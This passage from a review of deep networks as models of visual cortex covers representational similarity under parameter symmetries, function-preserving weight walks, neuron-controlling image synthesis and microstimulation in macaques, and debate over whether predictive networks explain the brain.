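In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A large class of weight changes leaves the function unchanged, and these changes alter the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. For instance, a new unit with an output weight of zero doesn't affect the function but still adds to the similarity between stimuli. Copying the unit and scaling it up can make it dominate the similarity matrix.

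Exclusive-or is a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. In one demonstration, small networks with two thresholded units solved it in two distinct ways, and the similarity matrices of the two types were nearly uncorrelated. Adding units to a network of one type could make its similarity matrix closely resemble that of the other type without changing the function it computed.

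Theiss and colleagues therefore split the similarity matrix into an essential part, from features that contribute to the function, and an auxiliary part. As in linear networks, minimising the weights can make the geometry unique, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Building on this result, Yamins and Nayebi show that their theorems extend to the essential part of an RSA or CKA comparison, and that the auxiliary part can outweigh it.

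### Walking away from a trained network

These alterations use known symmetries. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader search. Starting from a trained network, the method finds combinations of weight changes that barely affect the outputs on a fixed set of stimuli. It takes a small step along one of these flat directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few training steps, and recalculates the flat directions when needed. Researchers can also steer the search, for example by choosing steps that make the internal activity less like the original network's.

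They first tried this on recurrent networks with 64 units that had to remember three bits. Each bit recorded whether the last pulse on its input channel was positive or negative, so there were eight possible memories. The trained networks stored these memories as eight fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. During an unsteered walk, the fixed points disappeared, and activity kept moving within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that didn't affect the output. The network still performed the task with over 99.9% accuracy, but it held its memories by a different mechanism.

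The differences showed up in unusual conditions. One steered network recovered less well from disturbances to its activity, and another lost its memories during long gaps without input. The steered networks stayed near their new solutions when Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training. By contrast, networks trained separately from random starting weights had very similar internal activity. Ordinary training evidently reached only a small part of the range of stable solutions.

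The second test used a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues changed its weights to reduce the highest CKA between any of its layers and any of the original's, while keeping its outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs of scenes. The change was only 1.3% of the size of the original weights, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the changed network was less similar to the original than any of seven other trained networks, or even an untrained transformer, was. Damage can't explain this, because random weight changes that reduced accuracy as much left CKA above 0.98.

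They also steered the transformer towards a larger one. The average CKA across layers rose from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller network kept 96% of its original predictions on the images used to hold its outputs fixed and about 90% on new ImageNet photographs. So separate training had left these two networks much less similar than their function allowed.

### One network, two Brain-Scores

Huang and colleagues then steered networks to predict macaque IT better or worse, starting from an 86-million-weight transformer that led the Brain-Score neural leaderboard. Its IT score ended at 0.618 when steered down and 0.719 when steered up. That difference of about 0.10 is larger than the range of about 0.075 across seven different trained networks. At least 94% of the steered networks' classification decisions stayed the same, and their scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed.

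Much of this range comes from fitting the particular recording sites and images that guided the walk. On sites and images that were not used to guide it, the two endpoints differed by 0.039, which is a fairer estimate of how much the match to IT changed. That is still about half the spread across the seven networks, so a difference of a few hundredths between two networks on this benchmark is weak evidence that one has a better architecture or training goal.

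The experiment doesn't show how much scores vary between ordinary training runs. The researchers used brain data to search for high and low scores, so they measured what scores are possible for a given function. Training many copies of the network from different random starts would measure the usual variation.

### Do the theorems and the walks conflict?

The transformer result is not a clear counterexample to the theorems because it relies on CKA, which a linear map can lower without breaking weak alignment, as in the copying example. Huang and colleagues measured the activity that a transformer passes from block to block. Yamins and Nayebi predict weak alignment in that activity and expect matching units only inside each block. A direct test would fit an unrestricted linear map between each layer of the original network and the steered one.

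Brain-Score does use regression, so its change is harder to dismiss. But that regression favours features that vary strongly. A walk could raise the score by strengthening features that IT neurons share, without adding information to the layer, or by changing which information the layer contains. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The memory network is a clearer case. An invertible linear map always turns a fixed point into another fixed point, so it can't turn the original solution into one whose activity keeps moving. Weak alignment must therefore have failed, but it failed mostly in directions that didn't affect the output, and a minimal network would have no such directions. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the task needs few units by steering another walk towards units they could delete. They cut the network from 64 units to 11, and it still performed perfectly.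 If the bound m/d applied to this network, it would guarantee counterparts for at most 17% of the original units.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the walks rely on spare capacity that real networks have but the theorems assume is absent. It is unclear how closely today's networks or the brain meet the theorems' conditions, which makes the theorems a weaker explanation of why the two match.

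Bo and colleagues found that linear predictivity tracked networks' behaviour less well than RSA and CKA did. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the untrained and inaccurate networks in that comparison. They expect linear predictivity to track behaviour better than the other two measures among networks that do a hard task well, and checking this would help to test their account.

Both the theorems and the walks indicate that harder tasks constrain networks more. Huang and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise different numbers of image categories. With more categories, fewer weight directions were flat, and the outputs changed more when the weights moved along the directions the walks followed. But even the smallest network trained on the most categories kept a large share of flat directions, so the task was still far from determining a single solution.

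### Does convergence come from the task or from training?

Networks trained separately often end up alike, and the task may not be the only reason. In an earlier study of recurrent networks, Ann Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar, even as their weights became more different. Contravariance predicts this, since many sets of weights can implement the same computation. Larger networks also varied less between training runs, yet in the newer experiments, larger networks had more flat directions. A larger network apparently has more solutions available, but training reaches a narrower range of them. The task can't explain that difference, so the training procedure probably contributes to the convergence.

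The same question arises for networks trained on different tasks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow and as their tasks get harder, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their proposed reason is that images and text reflect the same world, and a good enough network will model it. Contravariance is a narrower claim about networks that solve the same task, and it predicts a closer match. Critics of the Platonic hypothesis have argued that large networks inflate the similarity scores, and that networks can behave alike while representing things very differently. Another difficulty comes from Huang and colleagues' transformer experiments, which used the same collection of photographs as the original work on the hypothesis. In these experiments, similarity could fall or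 rise a long way while the networks' function barely changed.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* examined what 162 networks have in common. For each network, the researchers measured how similarly the second-to-last layer represented 22,248 photographs of objects, then broke those similarities down into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension from 0 to 1 by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54, about 64% of the ceiling set by repeating the analysis on a single network. Dimensions specific to a few networks contributed as much to the networks' similarity structure as the shared ones did, so the convergence is far from complete.

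The shared dimensions mostly concerned meaning. People judged that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions reflected a kind of object or concept, alone or together with a visual property, but they found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared. The shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted macaque IT better than the other half did.

Architecture, network size and the amount of training data didn't explain how much a network had in common with the others. Neither did ImageNet accuracy (correlation −0.04), which counts against any simple rule that better networks are more alike. But in one controlled comparison of ResNets with the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on geometric or simple image-processing tasks. The study didn't compare training algorithms, so a bias common to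 all the trained networks could still explain part of what they share.

The walks can separate the two causes. The properties a task requires are those that survive every function-preserving change, so a property that disappears during a walk must have come from something else, such as the training procedure. In the steered vision transformer, the image pairs the network represented as most alike still resembled each other in meaning and colour, but their spatial layouts were hardly more similar than those of random pairs. This fits the finding that the dimensions shared across networks are mostly about meaning. The evidence covers only the five closest pairs in each network, and holding a classifier's outputs fixed would tend to preserve meaning near its last layer. Repeating the test on earlier layers and with other tasks would show whether a task requires anything more specific.

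## Do experiments that intervene on the brain confirm the models?

Experiments that intervene on the brain confirm part of what modellers claim. Researchers can use networks to design images that drive chosen neurons in visual cortex to unusually high firing rates, which is good evidence that the networks capture how those neurons respond to images. Fewer experiments have disturbed the brain directly, and they give only weak support for the claim that a network's parts do the same work as the brain's. One of these experiments suggests that the brain uses a part that feedforward networks lack.

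Intervention is a stronger test than prediction because a wrong model can still predict responses well if the feature it uses is correlated with the right one, as gloss was with roundness in the earlier example. If a modeller used the gloss unit to design an image meant to excite the roundness neuron as much as possible, the image would be extremely glossy but not necessarily round, and the neuron might hardly respond.

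Images chosen in advance also reflect the experimenter's guesses about what matters to a neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. An experimenter testing for faces or curved edges would probably never have shown it those three images together.

### Designing images for V4

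In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs to control activity in monkey V4. The method had five steps:

1. Show the monkey a set of images and record the responses of V4 sites. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* gives the number as 5 to 40 at a time.
2. Use the network's units to build a predictor for each site, then freeze everything.
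3. Choose a goal, such as the highest possible response at one site.
4. Start from an arbitrary image and change its pixels a little at a time, in whatever direction brings the predicted responses closer to the goal.
5. Show the finished image to the monkey and record the real responses.

The team's simpler goal was to make a site respond beyond its natural range. According to the Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019), the synthesised images made neurons fire 39% faster than the highest rate for regular images. The synthesised images contained patches of repeating texture and did not look like natural objects.

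The harder goal was to drive one site while keeping the others quiet. MIT News reports that this worked for most of the neurons tested, with little increase in their neighbours' activity. Kar and DiCarlo (2024), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, add that the synthesised images did much better than the best natural images but did not fully achieve the goal.

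Driving one site alone is also a more informative test. A busy, high-contrast texture might excite many V4 neurons at once, so a high firing rate at one site doesn't prove that the network correctly predicts what that site responds to. Keeping the other sites quiet requires the network to predict how the sites differ.

The experiment also showed that the network's predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthesised ones, a weakness that ordinary tests had missed. The network therefore modelled each site's preferences well enough to control the site's activity, but it was much less reliable for images unlike those used to build it. Prediction scores were still useful, since Kar and DiCarlo report that accuracy on naturalistic images correlated strongly with the quality of control.

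### The same test with a network fitted to the neurons

In a similar experiment in mouse V1, also from 2019, researchers recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice while the animals viewed 5,000 photographs. They trained a small convolutional network directly on the responses rather than on a task. Overnight, they synthesised the image predicted to most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse, and over the following days they tested those images on the same neurons.

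In one mouse, the researchers compared each synthesised image with the best alternatives they could find: the Gabor patch that most excited the neuron's counterpart in the network, and photographs from a new set of 5,000.

| Alternative image | Neurons that responded more to the synthesised image (of 150) | Significantly more to the synthesised image | Significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
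| Best Gabor patch | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesised images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The textbook account of V1 as a bank of edge detectors predicts that a Gabor patch would be the best stimulus. The recordings confirmed that the network had captured something about these neurons that this account misses.

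The mouse result also limits what the V4 experiment can show about goal-driven modelling. A network that had never learned to recognise anything could also control neurons. Successful control therefore supports the network as a model of how the neurons respond, however it acquired its weights, but isn't evidence that a task shaped those neurons.

### Finding strong images without a model of the neuron

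In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the responses of neurons in monkey IT to guide the search. Their generative network, which had learned from ImageNet what natural images tend to look like, turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images but made no predictions about the neurons.

Each experiment began with 40 images based on random grey textures. The researchers measured how strongly an IT site responded to each image and kept the lists of numbers that had generated the ten most effective images. They made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the old ones, favouring those whose images had produced more firing. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

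Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The best evolved image and the best natural reference image produced significantly different responses in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. Some evolved images resembled faces or bodies, while others matched no recognisable object. The image evolved for one recording site looked a little like a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, and the site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of that person.

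The team checked the method on V1 neurons, whose preferred orientations can be found with simpler tests. The evolved images mostly contained the orientation the neuron preferred in those tests, so the search was finding real preferences. But separate runs on the same IT neuron produced similar but not identical images, so an evolved image is only one example of what the neuron responds to.

The evolved images show that an experimenter can drive a neuron very strongly without understanding it, by trying thousands of images and keeping the best. The V4 result is evidence for the network because experimenters used it to design the images before the neurons had responded to them. Ponce and colleagues also report that evolved images could drive the neurons more strongly than images optimised with network models of those neurons, which suggests that the models did not capture everything the neurons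 respond to.

### Stimulating IT where a network recommends

All three experiments changed the image without altering the brain's circuits. They test the input–response function, which is how a neuron's response depends on the image. Two systems can have the same function but compute it through different steps. To test whether a part of the network plays the same role as a part of the brain, researchers have to disturb both parts and compare the effects.

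Electrical stimulation can disturb the brain directly, but an ordinary network is little help in choosing where to apply it. A current affects whichever neurons are near the electrode, and most networks have no counterpart to distance across the cortex. Topographic networks have one because their designers place the units of each layer on a flat sheet and train nearby units to respond similarly.

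Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, trained such networks, based on ResNet-18, by minimising

contrastive loss + 0.25 · Σₖ (1 − corr(r, D))

The sum runs over the layers. For pairs of units in a layer, r measures how similarly the two units respond across images, and D is 1/(distance + 1). The second term is smallest when the closest units also respond most similarly. In the deepest layer, units that prefer the same category, such as faces, form patches, as neurons do in IT.

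The researchers then simulated the current. At distance d from the electrode, they added this much activity:

min(30 + γf, 200) · exp(−d/λ)

Here f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into extra firing, and 200 spikes per second is the maximum. The constant λ sets how far the effect spreads, and it increases with the current. At a distance of λ, the effect is 37% as strong as at the electrode.

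Two macaques had grids of electrodes in IT. The experiment went as follows:

1. Record the monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images.
2. Slide a simulated grid over the network's deepest layer until its 64 sites respond as much like the monkey's as possible. This pairs each real electrode with a place in the network.
3. For each candidate electrode, generate sequences of seven images that should gradually change the response at that site.
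4. Simulate stimulation in the network, and choose the electrodes and sequences with the largest predicted effect on choices.
5. Briefly show the monkey one image from a chosen sequence, then have it pick which of the sequence's two end images is more similar. On half the trials, stimulate the electrode for 200 milliseconds.

The experiments measured how far stimulation shifted the monkey's choices towards one end of the image sequence. In the first experiment, the predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. Judging by the reported p-values, these correlations were based on about 15 combinations of electrode and image sequence in the first monkey and 19 in the second. The network therefore helped to predict which combinations would work better, but the shifts were not significantly greater than zero overall.

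The second experiment allowed electrodes to be closer together, which gave more candidates. Only one monkey took part, because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated. This time, stimulation shifted choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), with a moderate average shift of about two-thirds of the standard deviation. But the correlation between predicted and observed shifts fell to 0.09, apparently based on about ten combinations.

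Neither experiment showed both a reliable change in behaviour and a successful prediction of which combinations would change it most. Mehrer and colleagues also had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and images, so it is unclear how much using the network to choose them contributed. The image sequences were based on the monkey's recordings and designed around the stimulated site, so stimulating that site might have shifted the monkey's choices even without the network's predictions.

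Even a clear success would have tested only the network's deepest layer, because the researchers applied the simulated current to that layer and inferred the network's choice from it. The experiment tests whether the layer's layout resembles that of IT and whether its activity relates to choices in a similar way. It doesn't test the earlier steps that turn an image into IT activity.

### What feedforward networks miss

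In another 2019 experiment from DiCarlo's laboratory, Kar and colleagues tested whether recognition depends on the ventral stream's recurrent connections, which feedforward networks lack. If it does, primates should do better than these networks on some images, and the IT activity needed to recognise those images should take longer to develop.

The team tested people, monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. They found 266 "challenge" images that monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" images on which the two performed about equally well. Then they recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and measured when a linear classifier using signals from those sites became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically took 115 milliseconds from the image's appearance for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images. IT began responding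 equally early to both, so the delay arose after the first signals arrived.

AlexNet explained about 44% of the explainable variance in the early IT response, between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% in the later response. Averaging scores over time partly obscures this failure to explain the later response.

Replacing an image with a scrambled pattern soon after it appears is thought to disrupt recurrent processing. When the monkeys saw an image for 34 to 167 milliseconds before the pattern replaced it, they did worse on challenge images than on control images. The difference disappeared when they saw the image for 267 milliseconds. This supports the recurrent explanation, although the pattern is another visual stimulus and doesn't disable any particular connection.

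Adding recurrent connections to a shallow network improved its predictions of the late response. Adding more feedforward layers also improved them, and the Simons Foundation reports that the deeper networks did about as well as the recurrent one. This is probably because repeating a step in the same layer can achieve much the same as passing the signal through another layer. Predicting the late response therefore can't establish that a network processes images recurrently. It also can't show where the brain's recurrent signals come from, which could be IT itself, earlier visual areas, or prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

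Kar and DiCarlo tested the last possibility in 2021 by silencing part of prefrontal cortex. IT activity then became more like that of a feedforward network. In a later review, they cited this work as evidence that recurrent connections are critical to the late part of the IT response.

This result is more specific than a low prediction score, because silencing one part of the brain reduced the mismatch with the network. It suggests that feedforward networks approximate the first pass through the ventral stream reasonably well but lack a contribution that depends on prefrontal cortex. But silencing an area doesn't reveal what it computes, and the effect could reach IT through other areas. A closer test would be to add a counterpart to prefrontal cortex to a network, silence that too, and check whether the same images become harder for both the network and the monkey.

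## Is a network that predicts cortex an explanation of cortex?

A network can accurately predict a brain area's responses, and even help experimenters control them, without explaining them. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the movements of the planets well, although the small circles on which it placed them don't exist. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) uses this example to warn neuroscientists against mistaking a good fit for an explanation. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* argues that much of the controversy over deep networks is about what counts as progress in neuroscience.

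A network could explain how a cortical area turns its inputs into its outputs, or why the area works that way rather than another. These explanations need different evidence, and a network can provide either explanation without the other.

### Matching parts and causes

In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a test of whether a model describes a mechanism or only predicts its behaviour. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisation in the real system, and the relationships between those variables must correspond to causal relationships between the parts. If one layer of a network drives the next, for example, the brain area that matches the first layer should drive the area that matches the second. Cao and Yamins (2021) take this test as their starting point in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*.

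Cao and Yamins give an example of a network that predicts well but fails their test for explanation, which requires a model's parts to correspond to parts of the real system. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and it predicted responses to new inputs well. But the cell has no chain of seven subsystems to match the layers, and the network's units don't correspond to molecules or any other part of the cell. The simulation passes the test because its variables correspond to real parts such as ion channels.

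The same objection could be made to goal-driven networks, because their units produce no spikes and don't divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and the brain probably doesn't learn as they do. Cao and Yamins reply that every mechanistic model leaves out detail. A textbook diagram of a synapse doesn't look like any real synapse, yet it explains how a signal crosses from one neuron to the next. Experimenters who explain behaviour by averaged spike counts assume that the exact timing of each spike matters little for that behaviour, and so do modellers who treat a unit's output as a firing rate.

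### How much detail to keep

Cao and Yamins propose two limits on what a model can leave out. One is that the model must be runnable, or able to take new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behaviour in question. A diagram with one box per visual area fails because it cannot take a photograph and return the name of an object. The ideal observer in the 2014 experiment on IT also fails, because it received the category labels instead of computing them from the image.

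The other limit comes from differences between individuals. Neuroscientists want to explain the macaque visual system in general, but no two macaques have matching sets of neurons in V4 or IT. If a detail varies between healthy animals that see equally well, it is hard to argue that the mechanism they share depends on it. Cao and Yamins therefore use the same kind of mapping to compare a network with an animal as to compare two animals. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* later turned this idea into a practical test.

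The second limit excludes some models that would perform well. A single, very wide layer can approximate anything a deep network computes, so it could in principle recognize objects as well as a monkey does. But it would have no separate layers corresponding to V2 and V4, and no reasonable mapping between two monkeys' brains merges all their visual areas into one.

By these criteria, Cao and Yamins consider deep convolutional networks reasonably good, though incomplete, mechanistic models of rapid object recognition. Part of their evidence is that a network's predictions correlate with IT responses at about 0.70, while the correlation between monkeys is about 0.8 in unpublished measurements. They give the network's corrected correlation as 0.93, or about 87% of the variance. Dividing 0.70 by 0.8 gives 0.88, or about 77%, so the published estimate looks too high.

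A more serious difficulty is that matching activity addresses mainly the first half of Kaplan and Craver's test. It shows that units and neurons respond alike, but the responses could have different causes. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver, describes a more direct test by Sexton and Love in 2022. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a deep neural network (DNN) and tested how well the network then categorised images. Even activity from earlier visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer. If each layer did the same job as its matching area, activity from an early area should have worked in an early layer. The result counts against a simple pairing of layers with areas, but it isn't decisive, because errors that enter an early layer can grow as they pass through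 the layers after it.

The right amount of detail also depends on what the model is for. Cao and Yamins compare the brain with a computer chip. Engineers can accurately describe a chip as a set of logic gates that handle only zeros and ones if it runs below a certain speed. Above that speed, its voltages may no longer behave like zeros and ones. Similarly, describing the brain by its firing rates could be enough to explain how it recognises a briefly shown object, but not how it performs a task that depends on precise timing.

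Differences between brains can't settle the question alone, because healthy brains also share many features that a model of object recognition can ignore, such as a need for oxygen. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) finds no consensus on which levels of abstraction are relevant, or even on what defines a level. According to *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, in the BJPS Review of Books, the philosopher Chirimuuta regards competing frameworks as different sets of simplifying assumptions, none intrinsically more realistic than the others. On her view, a network could pass Cao and Yamins's test and still be only one useful simplification among several.

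### Weight sharing and backpropagation

Colaço and colleagues suggest judging a model only on the features that the modeller attributes to the brain. For example, nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a difference in number is no objection to the model. The same approach applies to two features of convolutional networks that the brain is unlikely to use literally.

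Weight sharing means using identical templates at every position in the image. A trained network doesn't need to share its weights, because it would compute the same outputs if every position were given its own copy of the templates after training. The claim about the adult brain is only that neurons at different positions respond to similar features.

Cao and Yamins limit this claim to the centre of gaze, where they argue that recordings support it. If neurons further out respond to different features, a convolutional network misdescribes how those neurons work as well as how they develop.

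The other objection is that the networks are trained by backpropagation, which is biologically implausible. This counts strongly against claims about how IT learns, but not against claims about how adult IT processes an image, because those compare IT only with the trained network.

The training method can still matter to a model of the adult brain, because it affects which solution the network finds. Codol and colleagues found that networks trained with reinforcement learning matched monkey motor cortex better than networks trained with supervised learning, and Huang and colleagues found stable solutions that ordinary training didn't reach. If evolution and development favour different solutions than backpropagation does, a network could do the task as well as an animal but work differently.

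### Why an area works as it does

How a network got its weights doesn't matter to whether it explains how a cortical area works. A network designed by hand or fitted to neural data could give a correct explanation, provided that its parts match the brain's and that disturbing one of them affects the network as disturbing the matching part affects the brain.

The training task matters when the question is why a cortical area works the way it does. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, observe that neuroscientists ask this less often than they ask how brains work. They propose training networks on tasks that people do and checking when the networks develop the same behaviour and neural properties as people, and they describe successes in vision and hearing. The explanation has the form "this area has this property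 because a system with this kind of architecture had to do this task".

Explaining a property of cortex by the task it serves requires a comparison with other tasks. Suppose that 90 out of 100 networks trained to recognise objects develop a property found in inferior temporal cortex (IT). If 90 out of 100 networks trained to estimate distance also develop it, finding the property in IT gives no reason to prefer one task over the other. If only 10 of the distance networks develop it, someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour object recognition by nine to one.

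The architecture needs the same kind of check. If untrained networks also have the property, training on the task didn't produce it. If only one architecture develops it, the task alone can't explain it.

Autoencoders matched IT poorly, which counts against explaining IT by a need to store images economically. But networks trained to tell individual images apart matched IT as well as networks trained to name objects. The evidence therefore supports the broad explanation that IT has to represent what distinguishes one thing from another better than it supports the specific explanation that IT has to sort things into named categories.

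A rival network's failure is informative only if the network had a fair chance of succeeding, and the indirectly trained torque networks in the study of limb position may not have had one. The ranking of tasks should also stay the same when the rest of the set-up changes, but the ranking of action recognition did not. Rivals are still needed even if contravariance holds and each hard task has few solutions, because two different hard tasks could both require the same property.

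Beating every rival would show only that the task is enough to produce the property in a network, not that it produced the property in the animal. Serre and Pavlick point out that biological mechanisms depend on the path that evolution and development took, while larger networks and datasets improve predictions without following that path. An area might have a property because an ancestor needed it for something else. Comparing species that face different demands, or animals raised with different visual experience, would test the historical claim more directly.

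### Replacing one opaque system with another

Even a network with the right parts and the right task may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Serre and Pavlick warn that neuroscientists risk replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. They describe networks trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests they hadn't learned the laws. If a network can miss a simple rule that generated all its training data, accurate predictions of cortex are poor evidence that a network has found the brain's rules.

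The usual reply is that a network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, remove any connection, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Lindsay (2023) argues in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can therefore use networks to test causal claims about behaviour. If an animal's neural activity and behaviour change together, they can make the same neural change in a network and see whether the same change in behaviour follows. If it does, the neural change could be responsible for the change in the animal's behaviour, though the actual cause may be different. Researchers have also inspected some networks, such as Sussillo and colleagues' model of reaching, and explained how they work.

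Serre and Pavlick describe similar work on language models. Given the word "good", a model can produce its opposite or its Spanish translation, depending on which direction researchers add to its internal activity. The same directions work in many contexts. Serre and Pavlick suggest testing whether simple arithmetic on patterns of human brain activity also captures relationships between meanings. Studying the network would have produced a new hypothesis about the brain, even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

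But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe every part and connection. The methods found patterns in its activity but didn't reveal how it processed information. Researchers have the same access to a goal-driven network, and they also know what it was trained to do, which gives them some idea of which computations to look for.

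Colaço and colleagues distinguish understanding the network from understanding how it corresponds to the brain. A researcher might know what each unit computes and still not know why a particular weighted sum of 1,000 units predicts a neuron's activity. They also expect networks to become easier to understand as scientists gain experience with them.

### Networks fitted directly to recordings

Networks trained only to reproduce neural recordings show what a model can do without a task. In the best-known example, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained the main part of a network on recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice, covering more than 900 minutes of natural video. The network also received each mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

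The team then froze this shared core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice. The noise-corrected correlation between predicted and recorded responses passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of video from each new mouse. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for drifting stripes, flashing dots and other patterns absent from training. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for an orientation, the network's estimate of that orientation typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees.

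The network also captured some anatomical information. It predicts each neuron's response from the core's output using 512 weights. Given only these weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Part of that success could come from recording quality, which varies with depth in the cortex, but the weights still improved accuracy when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth.

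Wang and colleagues write that such data-driven models are overtaking task-driven ones. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* also describes the leading mouse model as data-driven, and cites a study in which pretraining on computer vision tasks helped little. Where goal-driven networks no longer predict best, the case for them has to rest on what they explain.

Bertram and colleagues found processing stages unlike the mouse's in this network. They also averaged four measures of similarity to recordings from mouse V1. The average was around 0.3 in the early feedforward layers, 0.53 in the recurrent stage, 0.38 in the readout stage after it, and 0.48 at the output, which training had directly matched to neurons. Many outputs also responded only briefly to the test patterns, unlike neurons in V1.

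Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrence to the early layers and limiting the number of separate features in the readout. They note that a network can predict accurately without its internals resembling the brain's, but researchers need that resemblance to study mechanisms or simulate interventions with the network.

Other researchers see fitted networks mainly as instruments. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used them to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than any animal could view, but acknowledges that its conclusions rest mostly on predicted responses. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) argues that such networks should inform interpretable models rather than replace them.

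*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) objects that models of this kind don't directly explain how receptors, the balance of excitation and inhibition, or anatomical connections generate the activity they predict. Goal-driven networks usually leave out the same biology, so training on a task doesn't answer this objection. Cao and Yamins would answer that a model of object recognition may not need that much detail.

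Training a network on a task can offer a possible reason for the cortex's responses. Wang's network learned to reproduce the responses of mouse neurons. If those neurons had preferred different features, the same training would have aimed to reproduce those preferences instead, so the network's success doesn't explain why mice have the preferences they do. A goal-driven network is trained to perform a task, so it could have turned out quite unlike the cortex. If it matches the cortex and networks trained on rival tasks don't, that is evidence that the task matters.

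Researchers can also change a goal-driven network's training task or images and use the retrained network to predict how cortex should differ in an animal raised under those conditions, even if nobody has recorded from such an animal. Wang's network was trained on recordings from mice with ordinary visual experience, and that training provides no basis for predicting how a different upbringing would change their neurons.
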